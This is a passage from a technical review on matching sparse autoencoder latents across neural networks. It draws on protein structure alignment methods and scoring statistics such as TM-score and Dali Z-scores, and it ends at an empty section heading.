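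The starting point made a large difference on the sphere with three concentrations. Gromov-Wasserstein matching alone ended more than 90° from the true rotation in 4 to 8 of 10 runs, for every number of points tried up to 256. No run of the combined method was that far off with eight or more points.

### Images, mirror images and lung cells

For the image experiments, Syrota and colleagues aligned models using samples that had no images in common. Each model's sample contained 3,000 images for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 7,500 for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. The researchers then counted how often a test image's nearest match among 10,000 candidates in the other model (about 20,000 for CelebA) was the same image.

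| Images | Priors of the two models | NGMA | Best rival without pairs or labels | Rigid map fitted on true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Both Gaussian | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| MNIST | Different | 95.5% | 57.1% | 51.2% |
| FashionMNIST | Both Gaussian | 71.9% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| FashionMNIST | Different | 87.1% | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| CelebA | Both Gaussian | 80.4% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| CelebA | Different | 81.8% | 75.7% | 99.0% |

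The methods compared with NGMA included mini-vec2vec and the *Rosetta Stone* method of Schnaus and colleagues. NGMA's advantage is largest for models with different priors on MNIST and FashionMNIST, where even a rigid map fitted on the true pairs does badly. With matching Gaussian priors on the same two datasets, its lead is small, and on FashionMNIST it is well within the variation between runs. NGMA also has more information in this comparison, because it uses the models' decoders, while methods that fit a rotation need only the representations.

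The CelebA averages combine two very different outcomes. NGMA succeeded in 28 of 35 runs and mapped most faces to their mirror images in the other seven. Plain Gromov-Wasserstein matching failed in ten runs, and NGMA succeeded in three of those. In both methods' failed runs, 87–99% of faces were mapped to their own reflections and at most 11% to themselves. The wrong map fits almost as well as the right one because a left-right flip preserves the distances between images and nearly preserves the distribution of faces.

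A few known correspondences can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Maiorca (2026) argues in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* that they break the symmetry between models' incompatible coordinate systems. One known pair would usually be enough to choose between the true map and its mirror image, if those are the only options and the face isn't itself symmetrical. According to Syrota and colleagues, the general case requires one more pair than the dimension of the data surface, if the points are close together and in general position.

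They also aligned models of gene activity in lung cells, each trained on different cells from the same tissue. In the best case, NGMA found the correct partner for 38% of 10,000 held-out cells, compared with 0.01% by chance, and matched about nine in ten to a cell of the right type. With Euclidean distances, it failed in most runs.

NGMA has only been tested on spaces of equal dimension. The guarantees cover the best possible solution, which the solver may not reach, and they don't establish how many samples are enough.

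### Training that spreads representations evenly

Syrota and colleagues warn that some training methods remove the asymmetry that blind matching needs. Contrastive training pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes all others apart, usually on the surface of a sphere. Pushing them apart favours an even spread, which looks the same after any rotation. A newer method, LeJEPA, pushes representations towards a round Gaussian cloud, which also looks the same after any rotation. If two models reached either distribution, their distances might match perfectly without determining the alignment.

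Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec aligned contrastively trained text embedding models with high accuracy, so those models' representations must have kept enough uneven structure for blind matching to work. There is still reason to expect blind matching to get harder if future training methods spread representations more evenly.

### Nearly equal distances between decoder directions

Two decoder directions with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. Random directions in 512 dimensions have cosines close to zero, so the distances between them vary by only about 2% around 1.41. A dictionary of 4,096 such directions has about 8.4 million pairwise distances, nearly all between 1.32 and 1.51.

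An exact copy of this dictionary could still be matched, because each latent has 4,095 distances and even tiny differences in them would identify it, but two SAEs don't produce exact copies. Suppose that after the correct rotation each latent has a cosine of 0.7 with its partner, and the rest is independent noise. The correlation between the two distance tables would then be about 0.7², or 0.49. Over millions of distances, the correct matching would probably still fit best, but each distance carries so little information that a search would have almost nothing to guide it. The sorted lists wouldn't help much either, because the average distance would differ between latents by only about 0.0005.

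Trained dictionaries depart from this picture. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in SAEs on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, cosines between latents and their nearest neighbours are substantially higher than for random directions. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, which puts the two less than 0.25 apart. Very close neighbours are more common in SAEs on Inception-v1, an image model.

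Nearby latents often have related meanings. *Llama Scope* (2024) starts from one latent that activates on historical catastrophes and collects its nearest neighbours in three SAEs trained at the same place in Llama 3.1 8B. All 36 relate to wars, pandemics, disasters and similar events. This is a single hand-picked example, but *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) finds more broadly that latents that tend to be active together lie closer together than random geometry would predict. It also finds that latents for mathematics and code form a region of their own.

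Clusters like these give a matcher landmarks, but the same departures can also create ties. Two latents with a cosine of 0.97 have almost the same distances to everything else, so swapping them barely changes the fit. Regular arrangements can also create ties. If twelve latents, one for each month, are evenly spaced around a circle, there are 24 ways to lay the circle on itself (12 rotations and 12 reflections), and all of them preserve the distances between months, much as in a TIM barrel. A latent for Christmas, lying closest to December, would rule out all but two: the correct one and a reflection that swaps November with January. A latent for something that happens in July but not in May would rule out the reflection.

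Some feature families in image models might behave like this, such as curve detectors that respond to curves at different angles. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) finds meaningful structure within the curve family in an ordinary SAE on InceptionV1, but much less distinct boundaries between families. If that is typical, whole families may be unreliable landmarks in ordinary SAEs.

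### Neighbours agree better than distances

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that independently trained models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, and so share more geometry. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence included similarity scores between vision and language models, which rose with the models' ability.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size inflates many of these scores. With a fixed number of inputs, widely used measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs, give wider models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers and deeper models have more pairs to choose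 from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which input in one model was paired with which in the other, recomputed the best score each time, and counted only the part of the original score above the level expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, which measures the fit after the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared neighbours, which counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. The distances to those neighbours didn't agree. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which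 inputs are near which, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper adds a measure that is meant to be global but also ignores distances. This measure builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two trees share. All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the results had a correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour measure. The paper concludes that models share global structure too, as long as one compares connections and not lengths.

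The tree is less global than this suggests. A minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Its close agreement with a measure of shared neighbours is therefore unsurprising.

Their results on distances are more useful for matching. You and colleagues gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

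w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

Here D_X and D_Y are the distance in each model, rescaled to a common size, and a smaller τ is stricter. The local score kept 85.6% of its unweighted value at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01, and the tree score fell by nearly the same proportions. The first two figures are consistent with distances that typically differ by roughly 10–17%. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the purpose. Differences of that size would mostly fall within Dali's 20% tolerance, but they are far larger than the 2% by which distances between random decoder directions vary.

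### Why close neighbours might be more reliable

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a statistical model that would produce this pattern. They write a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones recording which attributes the input has, and it is the same for every model. M(X) gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A is the dictionary, with one direction per attribute. The strengths, the dictionary and the noise vary between models.

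Suppose each input has 20 attributes of equal strength. Two inputs that share ten of them have a cosine of about 0.5, plus an error from noise and from dictionary directions that aren't quite perpendicular. If the error is at most 0.1, this cosine is between 0.4 and 0.6 in every model. For inputs that share no attributes, the cosine is between −0.1 and 0.1, and its exact value depends entirely on the model. The first pair would therefore be closer than the second in every model, but the ranking of unrelated inputs could differ from model to model.

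Some of their evidence supports this. Centring and rescaling the representations consistently increased the measured similarity between models, and comparing SAE activations instead of raw representations often did too. Language and embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as we would expect if more training data reduces the noise.

Real dictionaries don't meet the conditions of the formal guarantee. With 128 active latents per input, the guarantee requires every pair of directions to have a cosine below about 0.008, but Bangachev and colleagues measured an average magnitude of a few hundredths. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which all the small errors add up. If they mostly cancel, the total error would be far smaller and the explanation could still hold.

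The model treats the dictionary as specific to each network and assumes only that its directions are nearly perpendicular. If that description were complete, the small differences between decoder distances would contain nothing that two networks share, and matching latents by decoder directions alone would fail. The networks would share only which attributes occur in which inputs, which favours the earlier idea of matching latents by their joint activity. However, the clusters that Li and colleagues found suggest that decoder directions may still contain some shared information, because co-activation seems to affect them.

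### Scores that favour short distances

These results support Dali's choice to give short distances more weight, but they concern inputs, mostly compared between vision and language models. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on decoder directions. The case for this weighting is also weaker for two training runs of one architecture. McCann found that a single rotation aligns most of the activity between such runs, so long distances should largely agree as well.

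They also complicate the earlier suggestion to make Dali's tolerance about ten times smaller for latents. If decoder distances differ between models by 10% or more, as the distances between inputs seem to, such a strict score would reject most correct matches. Counting shared neighbours may work better than comparing distances. One would link each latent to its ten nearest neighbours and look for the matching that preserves the most links, which is essentially the contact-map overlap used for proteins. With 4,096 latents, a random matching would preserve about 0.24% of the links.

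However, discarding long distances can create new ties. If two groups of latents have the same internal pattern and no links to anything else, swapping them doesn't change how well the matching fits, even if their distances to the rest of the dictionary would have distinguished them. Adding the links of a minimum spanning tree would connect every group to the others, but there would be few of these links, and some would join latents that are almost as far apart as random directions. At those distances, small errors can easily change which link the tree includes.

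## Features that split, merge or go missing

Two protein aligners may disagree about which residues match, but they start from the same residues. Anyone who determines the structure of a 150-residue protein finds the same 150 residues in the same order, apart from a few that the experiment may fail to resolve. A dictionary's latents, by contrast, depend on the training run, and a second run on the same model produces a somewhat different set. Some latents in one set then have no partner in the other, and some correspond to several.

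### Same model, different seed

Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions (the vectors that determine when each latent activates), and counted a latent as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents passed this test. Training more SAEs increased the share of latents with a counterpart only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight.

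The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from a larger dictionary on a larger model, and overlap tended to fall as either grew. Overlap also fell when more latents could be active at once, but rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest activations on each input, while ReLU SAEs use a penalty to discourage activity.

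Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. The latent matched to it in the second SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another run finds.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. High agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed, which is also the most likely explanation for McCann's matching decoder directions.

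### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They counted two latents as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, at least partly because the test compares only decoder directions and the dictionaries are smaller. Most latents had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

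The recurring latents contribute most to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to both than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

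The unstable latents of different SAEs seem to lie in much the same region of activation space. A classifier trained to identify them from their decoder directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE recovers this region but divides it along different axes. That is plausible, but the region's effective dimension is around 60% of that of the full space, so even unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal.

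One could train several SAEs on each model and match only the latents that recur across them. The neighbourhood search proposed earlier works only if a latent and its five nearest neighbours all have counterparts in the other model. If each had a 95% chance of having a counterpart, about 74% of neighbourhoods would be usable, compared with about 1.6% if the chance were 50%. The 74% figure is optimistic because a latent that recurs across one model's SAEs may have no counterpart in another model.

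### More data and better coding

More training data seems to help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same test for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, ReLU | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK |
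|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a batch of inputs instead of to each input. Reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data, so an SAE that reconstructs well may still have poorly reproducible latents.

These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). Each SAE has at least 16,384 latents, so this would almost never happen by chance, and the runs probably started from the same random weights. A shared start would also help explain why, at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, although only 2% were closely aligned.

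Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two runs converge on the same latents as the training data grows. The most demanding condition is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. If two different dictionaries are equally good, two runs may learn different ones however much data they use.

Another approach changes how the SAE computes its activations. An ordinary SAE estimates them in one pass through its encoder. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, propose ConSDL, which has no encoder and instead finds the non-negative activations aⱼ that minimise

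½‖x − b − Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ

separately for each input. It then re-estimates the non-zero activations without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and updates the decoder directions. A further term discourages latents that are active together from pointing the same way.

On four small vision and language models, the matched decoder directions of ConSDL dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 17.6% above the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 1.9% above the best of them. The correlation between matched latents' activations was 0.78, which was 13.3% above the best alternative. ConSDL takes longer to train. Choi and colleagues leave open whether the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

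### Splitting and absorption

Dictionaries can also differ in how finely they divide the same features. Choi and colleagues found a latent for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary for the image model CLIP. A dictionary four times as large had six latents with similar directions, for details such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Researchers call this splitting. If we compare the dictionaries in the other direction, from larger to smaller, the six latents merge into one.

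For a simple example, suppose dictionary A has one latent for baseball. Dictionary B has three with the same decoder direction, for team names, pitching and field positions, and they are never active together. (Choi and colleagues found a similar split in Pythia-160M, though the numbers here are invented.) Define a latent's energy as its average squared activation, and let the three latents have 50%, 30% and 20% of the baseball latent's energy. By decoder direction, all three fit it perfectly. Another measure is activation similarity,

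ρⱼₖ = E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

where E is the average over inputs. For a split of this kind, ρ is the square root of each latent's share of the energy, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45.

Absorption happens when a specific latent encodes information that a general latent would otherwise represent. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but an SAE can use one fewer latent if its lion latent also encodes the first letter. The L latent is then active on other words starting with L but not on "lion".

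One-to-one matching has no right answer in the baseball example. It can pair the baseball latent with the one for team names, but it must then match the other two to unrelated latents or count them as missing. With absorption, it can pair L with L and lion with lion, which is reasonable but doesn't show that B's lion latent encodes some of what A's L latent encodes.

Protein residues don't split or merge as neural network features can. When evolution inserts or deletes residues, an aligner leaves gaps, so some residues have no partner. One long helix may line up with two shorter ones, but no residue corresponds to part of another.

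### Dividing latents by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues allow such divided matches. They run the same text through two SAEs trained at the same place in one model, so they need neither an overlay nor a blind search. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total energy. A transport plan moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other, where pⱼₖ is the amount moved from latent j to latent k. The method minimises the total cost Σ cⱼₖpⱼₖ, where cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ), plus a penalty that spreads the weight slightly and makes the plan unique. Dividing pⱼₖ by latent j's weight gives the fraction of j that corresponds to k.

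With energy weights, the baseball latent has exactly enough weight to cover its three partners, and the plan assigns them 50%, 30% and 20% of it. If every latent had the same weight, as in the Gromov-Wasserstein method described earlier, the baseball latent would have only enough to cover one of the three in a dictionary of equal size.

For absorption, suppose A's L latent has an energy of 10 and its lion latent has 2, and the two are equally strong on the word "lion". B's L latent is silent on that word and keeps an energy of 8, while its combined lion latent has 4. If we ignore the spreading penalty, the plan moves these amounts:

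| | B: L, except "lion" | B: lion and L combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: L | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A: lion | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The L latent sends 20% of its weight to the combined latent, which is exactly the share that B absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the fractions have this meaning for isolated groups of latents. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

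The cost is based on activations. Decoder directions could give a completely different answer, because a latent's direction and its activity are independent. Two examples show this. In the first, every activation vector is zg, where g is a fixed direction and z is a varying strength. Two latents share the direction g, but one activates for strengths up to 2 and the other for strengths above 2, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, every activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are perpendicular. Two latents with directions g₁ and g₂ both have activation z, so their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

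Latents with similar directions can also have different effects on the model's output. In another construction, two latents can have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and opposite effects, because the part of the direction they share doesn't influence the output.

The experiments compare SAEs that differ only in their random seed. In TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, one latent responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". 99% of its weight went to a similar latent in another SAE, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. A one-to-one method could report the pair as an ordinary match.

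Correspondence also depended on the text. In the same model, the average cost was 2.6% higher on passages about families than on passages about animals, and a fraction differed between the two topics in 91 of 120 tests. The difference in average cost did not hold up in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or TinyStories-33M, where the confidence intervals from ten seeds all included zero.

In those three models, the weaker latents caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. The least energetic latents, which together had about 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement, while the most energetic ones, with about half the energy, accounted for only 16–29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents tend to be less active.

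### Leaving some weight unmatched

This plan still has to place all the weight, even that of latents with no true counterpart. Unbalanced transport instead charges a price for unmatched weight. In one simple version, the method minimises

Σ cⱼₖpⱼₖ + λ × (unmatched weight in A + unmatched weight in B)

Matching one unit of weight avoids a penalty of λ on each side, so a match lowers the total cost only if it adds less than 2λ per unit. This threshold has a similar effect to the 20% tolerance in Dali's score.

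With the activation cost above, however, splitting raises the cost of correct matches. Setting λ to 0.5 accepts only pairs with ρ above 0.5, which would drop the latent for field positions. If a feature split into ten equal parts, each would have a ρ of 0.32 and the method would leave them all unmatched. A better measure might be the share of the smaller latent's energy that falls on inputs where the larger one is active. That would be 100% for every part, however fine the split. It would also be high for any latent that is active on almost every input, so it would need a correction.

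Protein researchers have a related method for finding shared parts, such as binding sites, in proteins that may otherwise differ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Interpretable Protein Substructure Alignment via Optimal Transport*, call it PLASMA. It works in four steps:

1. Describe each residue by a vector from a pretrained protein model, and compute a cost Cᵢⱼ for every pair of residues.
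2. Fill a table with exp(−Cᵢⱼ/τ), where a small τ favours the best pairs more strongly.
3. Rescale the columns to total 1, then the rows, and repeat a limited number of times.
4. Keep only the pairs whose weight is above a threshold.

PLASMA stops repeating the third step before it converges, because convergence would force every residue to have partners. Wang and colleagues consider this biologically meaningless for most residues.

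PLASMA was better than TM-align at distinguishing pairs of proteins that share a functional motif from pairs that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95–0.96 with three different protein models, compared with 0.78 for TM-align. PLASMA was also roughly 50 times as fast. The comparison favours PLASMA, because TM-align compares whole structures and PLASMA learned from labelled examples. A version without that training still scored 0.91–0.95, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on the labels.

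Parts of PLASMA would be hard to use on latents. The same pretrained model produces the vectors for both proteins, so they are comparable from the start, unlike latents from different networks. PLASMA's overall score also rewards consecutive residues that match consecutive residues, and latents have no such order. Stopping early only partly handles residues without a good partner, because each round ends by rescaling the rows so that every residue of the first protein has a total weight of 1. The threshold removes such a residue only if its weight is spread thinly. For dictionaries in which half the latents may have no counterpart, an explicit penalty for unmatched weight seems safer.

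### Agreement hidden by superposition

Two studies found that SAEs can reveal agreement between networks that comparing neurons misses, even though seed instability makes SAEs look like a poor basis for comparison. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts from the fact that networks can mix the same features differently across their neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other responds equally to that feature and two others, all independent, the two neurons' correlation is only 1/√3, or 0.58.

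In pairs of toy networks trained on the same 64 known features, SAE latents matched across the two networks much better than neurons did when the networks had 16 or 32 neurons. With 8 neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons did, possibly because the two networks had few features in common. SAEs also improved the match between two vision transformers trained from different seeds, at both layers tested. Between two ResNet50s, an older type of image network, likewise trained from different seeds, SAEs improved the match at a deep layer but worsened it at an intermediate one.

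*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem affects measures of overall similarity, including CKA. If two networks compress the same n features into m neurons using unrelated random projections, their CKA is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, this is about 0.09, even though the features are identical. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress their features less. In simulations, SAEs trained without access to the true features recovered most of the lost agreement.

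These results are compatible with seed instability because they are averages over whole representations and compare SAE latents with neurons, which often match poorly. SAE latents can match better than neurons on average even if many individual latents have no close counterpart.

One result from Longon and colleagues even points towards instability. When they used linear regression to predict one network's latents from the other's, the scores were almost always lower than when they predicted neurons from neurons. They suggest that the errors of the two SAEs add up. Splitting could also contribute, because a linear map can add three latents together to predict the one they split from, but it can't use that one latent to predict which of the three is active.

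Liu and colleagues also tested pretrained vision models, and in most comparisons one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because some of the agreement comes from the training. They trained the SAEs for each pair of models jointly and required each model's latents to reconstruct the other model's activations.

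### One dictionary for both models

Joint training can make matching unnecessary. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of latents for two models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the standard design. Each model has its own encoder, and the crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs to get a single list of activations. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, so latent 17 is the same latent in both. The relative lengths of its two vectors,

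R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

show which model uses it. A value near 0.5 means that both do, and a value near 1 means that only model A does.

Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents, because a latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training loss more than a latent that helps with only one model's. One way to reduce this bias, used in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), is to reserve some latents for shared features. Each reserved latent has the same decoder vector in both models and a sparsity penalty about 10–20% as large as that of the other latents. The reserved latents can then represent most of what the models have in common, which leaves the others freer to represent the differences.

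In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a shared dictionary on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The models split text into different tokens, so the method pairs activations at points where all four have processed the same text. In about half the training steps, one randomly chosen model determines which latents are active for all four. This prepares the dictionary for later use with a single model.

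The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 57.4% for an ordinary crosscoder, which did especially badly on one of the models. Its latents' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. Adding another model requires training only a new encoder and decoder, so the existing descriptions of the latents can be kept.

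The higher correlation comes partly from the training, which requires each model's latents to reconstruct the other models' activations. It therefore doesn't show that separate SAEs trained on the four models would learn the same latents. A different seed might also produce a different shared dictionary.

A shared dictionary looks like a better choice than matching separate ones if paired text is available and retraining is practical. It can't replace blind matching, because it requires running the same text through every model, and it doesn't show how the latents of two existing dictionaries correspond.

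## Scoring a match and telling it from chance

An alignment program returns its best match even when the two structures have nothing in common. Its users therefore need a score that allows for unmatched parts, and they need to know how high unrelated structures would score. Structural biologists largely agree on how to build such a score but still argue about what score to expect by chance, which is also the harder problem for feature dictionaries.

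### Why average distance misleads

RMSD averages over the matched residues only, so a program can lower it by matching fewer of them. Zhang and Skolnick (2004), in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, point out that a match covering half of a protein with an RMSD of 2 ångströms isn't necessarily more useful than one covering 80% with an RMSD of 3. They give an example from structure prediction, where a known structure (the template) is the starting point for modelling another protein. A template covering 94% of one protein led to a model with an RMSD of 4.4 ångströms, but using only the best-fitting half of the template raised the model's RMSD to 12.5.

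The TM-score avoids this problem and largely removes RMSD's sensitivity to a single misplaced segment:

TM-score = max (1/L) Σᵢ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

The sum runs over the matched pairs, dᵢ is the distance between the two residues of pair i, and "max" means the program looks for the overlay with the highest total. L counts all the residues of the reference protein, so a perfect match scores 1 and unmatched residues lower the score.

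Suppose two proteins of 150 residues have the same fold, except that the last 15 residues of one swing away from the rest. For this length, d₀ is about 4.6 ångströms. A pair of aligned residues 1 ångström apart adds 0.95 to the sum, and a pair 30 ångströms apart adds 0.02.

| Match between two 150-residue proteins | RMSD (ångströms) | TM-score |
|---|---|---|
| 135 pairs 1 ångström apart, 15 pairs 30 apart | 9.5 | 0.86 |
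| The same 135 pairs, with the tail left unmatched | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| All 150 pairs 9.5 ångströms apart | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| 30 pairs in exactly the same place, the rest unmatched | 0 | 0.20 |

RMSD can't distinguish the good match in the first row from the useless one in the third, and it ranks the tiny match in the last row above everything else. (The first row uses the overlay that fits the 135 good pairs. The Kabsch overlay would lower that RMSD somewhat by pulling the good pairs out of place.)

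### What 0.2 and 0.5 mean

Unrelated proteins also get some score, and with a fixed distance scale that score depends on their length. An older measure, the GDT score, averages the shares of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their partners. According to Zhang and Skolnick, a GDT score of 0.4 can be significant for a protein of 400 residues but is close to chance for one of 40. They therefore made the TM-score's scale grow with length:

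d₀ = 1.24 ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

This gives a scale of 2.3 ångströms for 50 residues and 6.4 for 300. With this scale, unrelated pairs drawn from 3,656 proteins scored about 0.17 on average, regardless of length, so biologists treat scores below about 0.2 as chance.

Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, measured the whole distribution. They took 6,684 proteins with little sequence similarity, slid the shorter protein of each pair along the longer one without gaps, and scored 71.6 million positions. The scores fitted an extreme value distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail:

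P(score ≥ x) = 1 − exp(−exp((0.1512 − x) / 0.0242))

By this formula, about 12% of random comparisons reach 0.2 and about 0.2% reach 0.3. Only one in 1.8 million reaches 0.5.

Xu and Zhang provide a second justification for the 0.5 level. They compared TM-scores with SCOP and CATH, two databases that sort proteins into folds, and found that most pairs well above 0.5 share a fold and most pairs below it don't. The probability of a shared fold rises steeply around 0.5, but 0.5 isn't a safe threshold on its own, because at exactly that score the probability is 37% by CATH's classes and 13% by SCOP's.

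These probabilities also depend on how common shared folds are among the pairs compared. Correct pairs are much rarer among latents. If two dictionaries of 4,096 latents match one to one, only one in 4,096 possible pairs is correct, so most pairs that reach a given score could be wrong even if wrong pairs rarely score that high.

### Dali's Z-score

Dali's raw score adds up agreement over pairs of residues, so large proteins get large scores. Dali corrects for this with a Z-score:

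Z = (S − μ(L)) / σ(L)

S is the raw score, and L is the geometric mean of the two proteins' lengths. μ(L) and σ(L) are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for unrelated structures of that size. A Z-score of 2 therefore means that the raw score is two standard deviations above the mean for unrelated structures.

Sahakyan and colleagues give the usual reading of Z-scores. A score below 2 isn't significant, 2 to 8 suggests possible common ancestry but needs more evidence, 8 to 19 makes common ancestry highly probable, and biologists treat it as established above 20. Other users set their own thresholds. *Comparison of the Internal Dynamics of Metalloproteases Provides New Insights* reports that MEROPS, a database of protein-cutting enzymes, requires a Z-score above 6 to place a structure in an existing clan.

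These levels come from tests on known protein families because, as Sahakyan and colleagues note, rigorous statistics are lacking. The correction for size is also incomplete, so larger proteins can still get higher Z-scores for the same degree of similarity.

Converting a Z-score into a probability using the normal distribution would be a mistake. A value at least five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million tries under a normal distribution, but about once in 1,100 under an extreme value distribution. At the latter rate, a search through a large database would produce many such hits by chance.

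### The search inflates the score

Xu and Zhang's formula describes unoptimised alignments. They didn't use TM-align or Dali to build it because those programs pick the best match from a huge number of possibilities, so the comparison is no longer random.

Under the formula, if a program tries N independent alignments and keeps the best, the score distribution moves up by 0.0242 × ln N. With 100 tries, the average score for unrelated proteins rises from about 0.17 to 0.28. The tries in a real search aren't independent, but the effect is similar in size. Fr-TM-align averaged 0.28 in the test described earlier, in which most pairs had different folds. Without this shift, the formula gives a score that high a probability of one in 200.

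Running the same search on structures known to be unrelated shows what scores arise by chance. *SABERTOOTH*, which describes an aligner, does this with 31,284 optimised alignments of unrelated pairs and sets the mean and standard deviation of its score according to the length of the shorter chain.

Decoys are another way to tell a match from chance. *A comparative analysis of the foamy and ortho virus capsid structures* studies small, mostly helical proteins, for which Dali returned many functionally unrelated matches with Z-scores above 2. The researchers made a decoy by reversing the direction of the alpha-carbon chain and rebuilding the other atoms around it, then ran it through Dali. The decoy has the same size and general shape as the real protein, so its best scores show how high a match can score by chance.

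Even a searched null can make chance matches look significant. Edgar and Sahakyan (2025) report in *Protein structure alignment significance is often exaggerated* that popular aligners overstate significance by up to six orders of magnitude. They attribute this to unrelated proteins' tendency to evolve similar local shapes, which produces more high-scoring false matches than the programs' statistics predict.

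### A chance level for dictionaries

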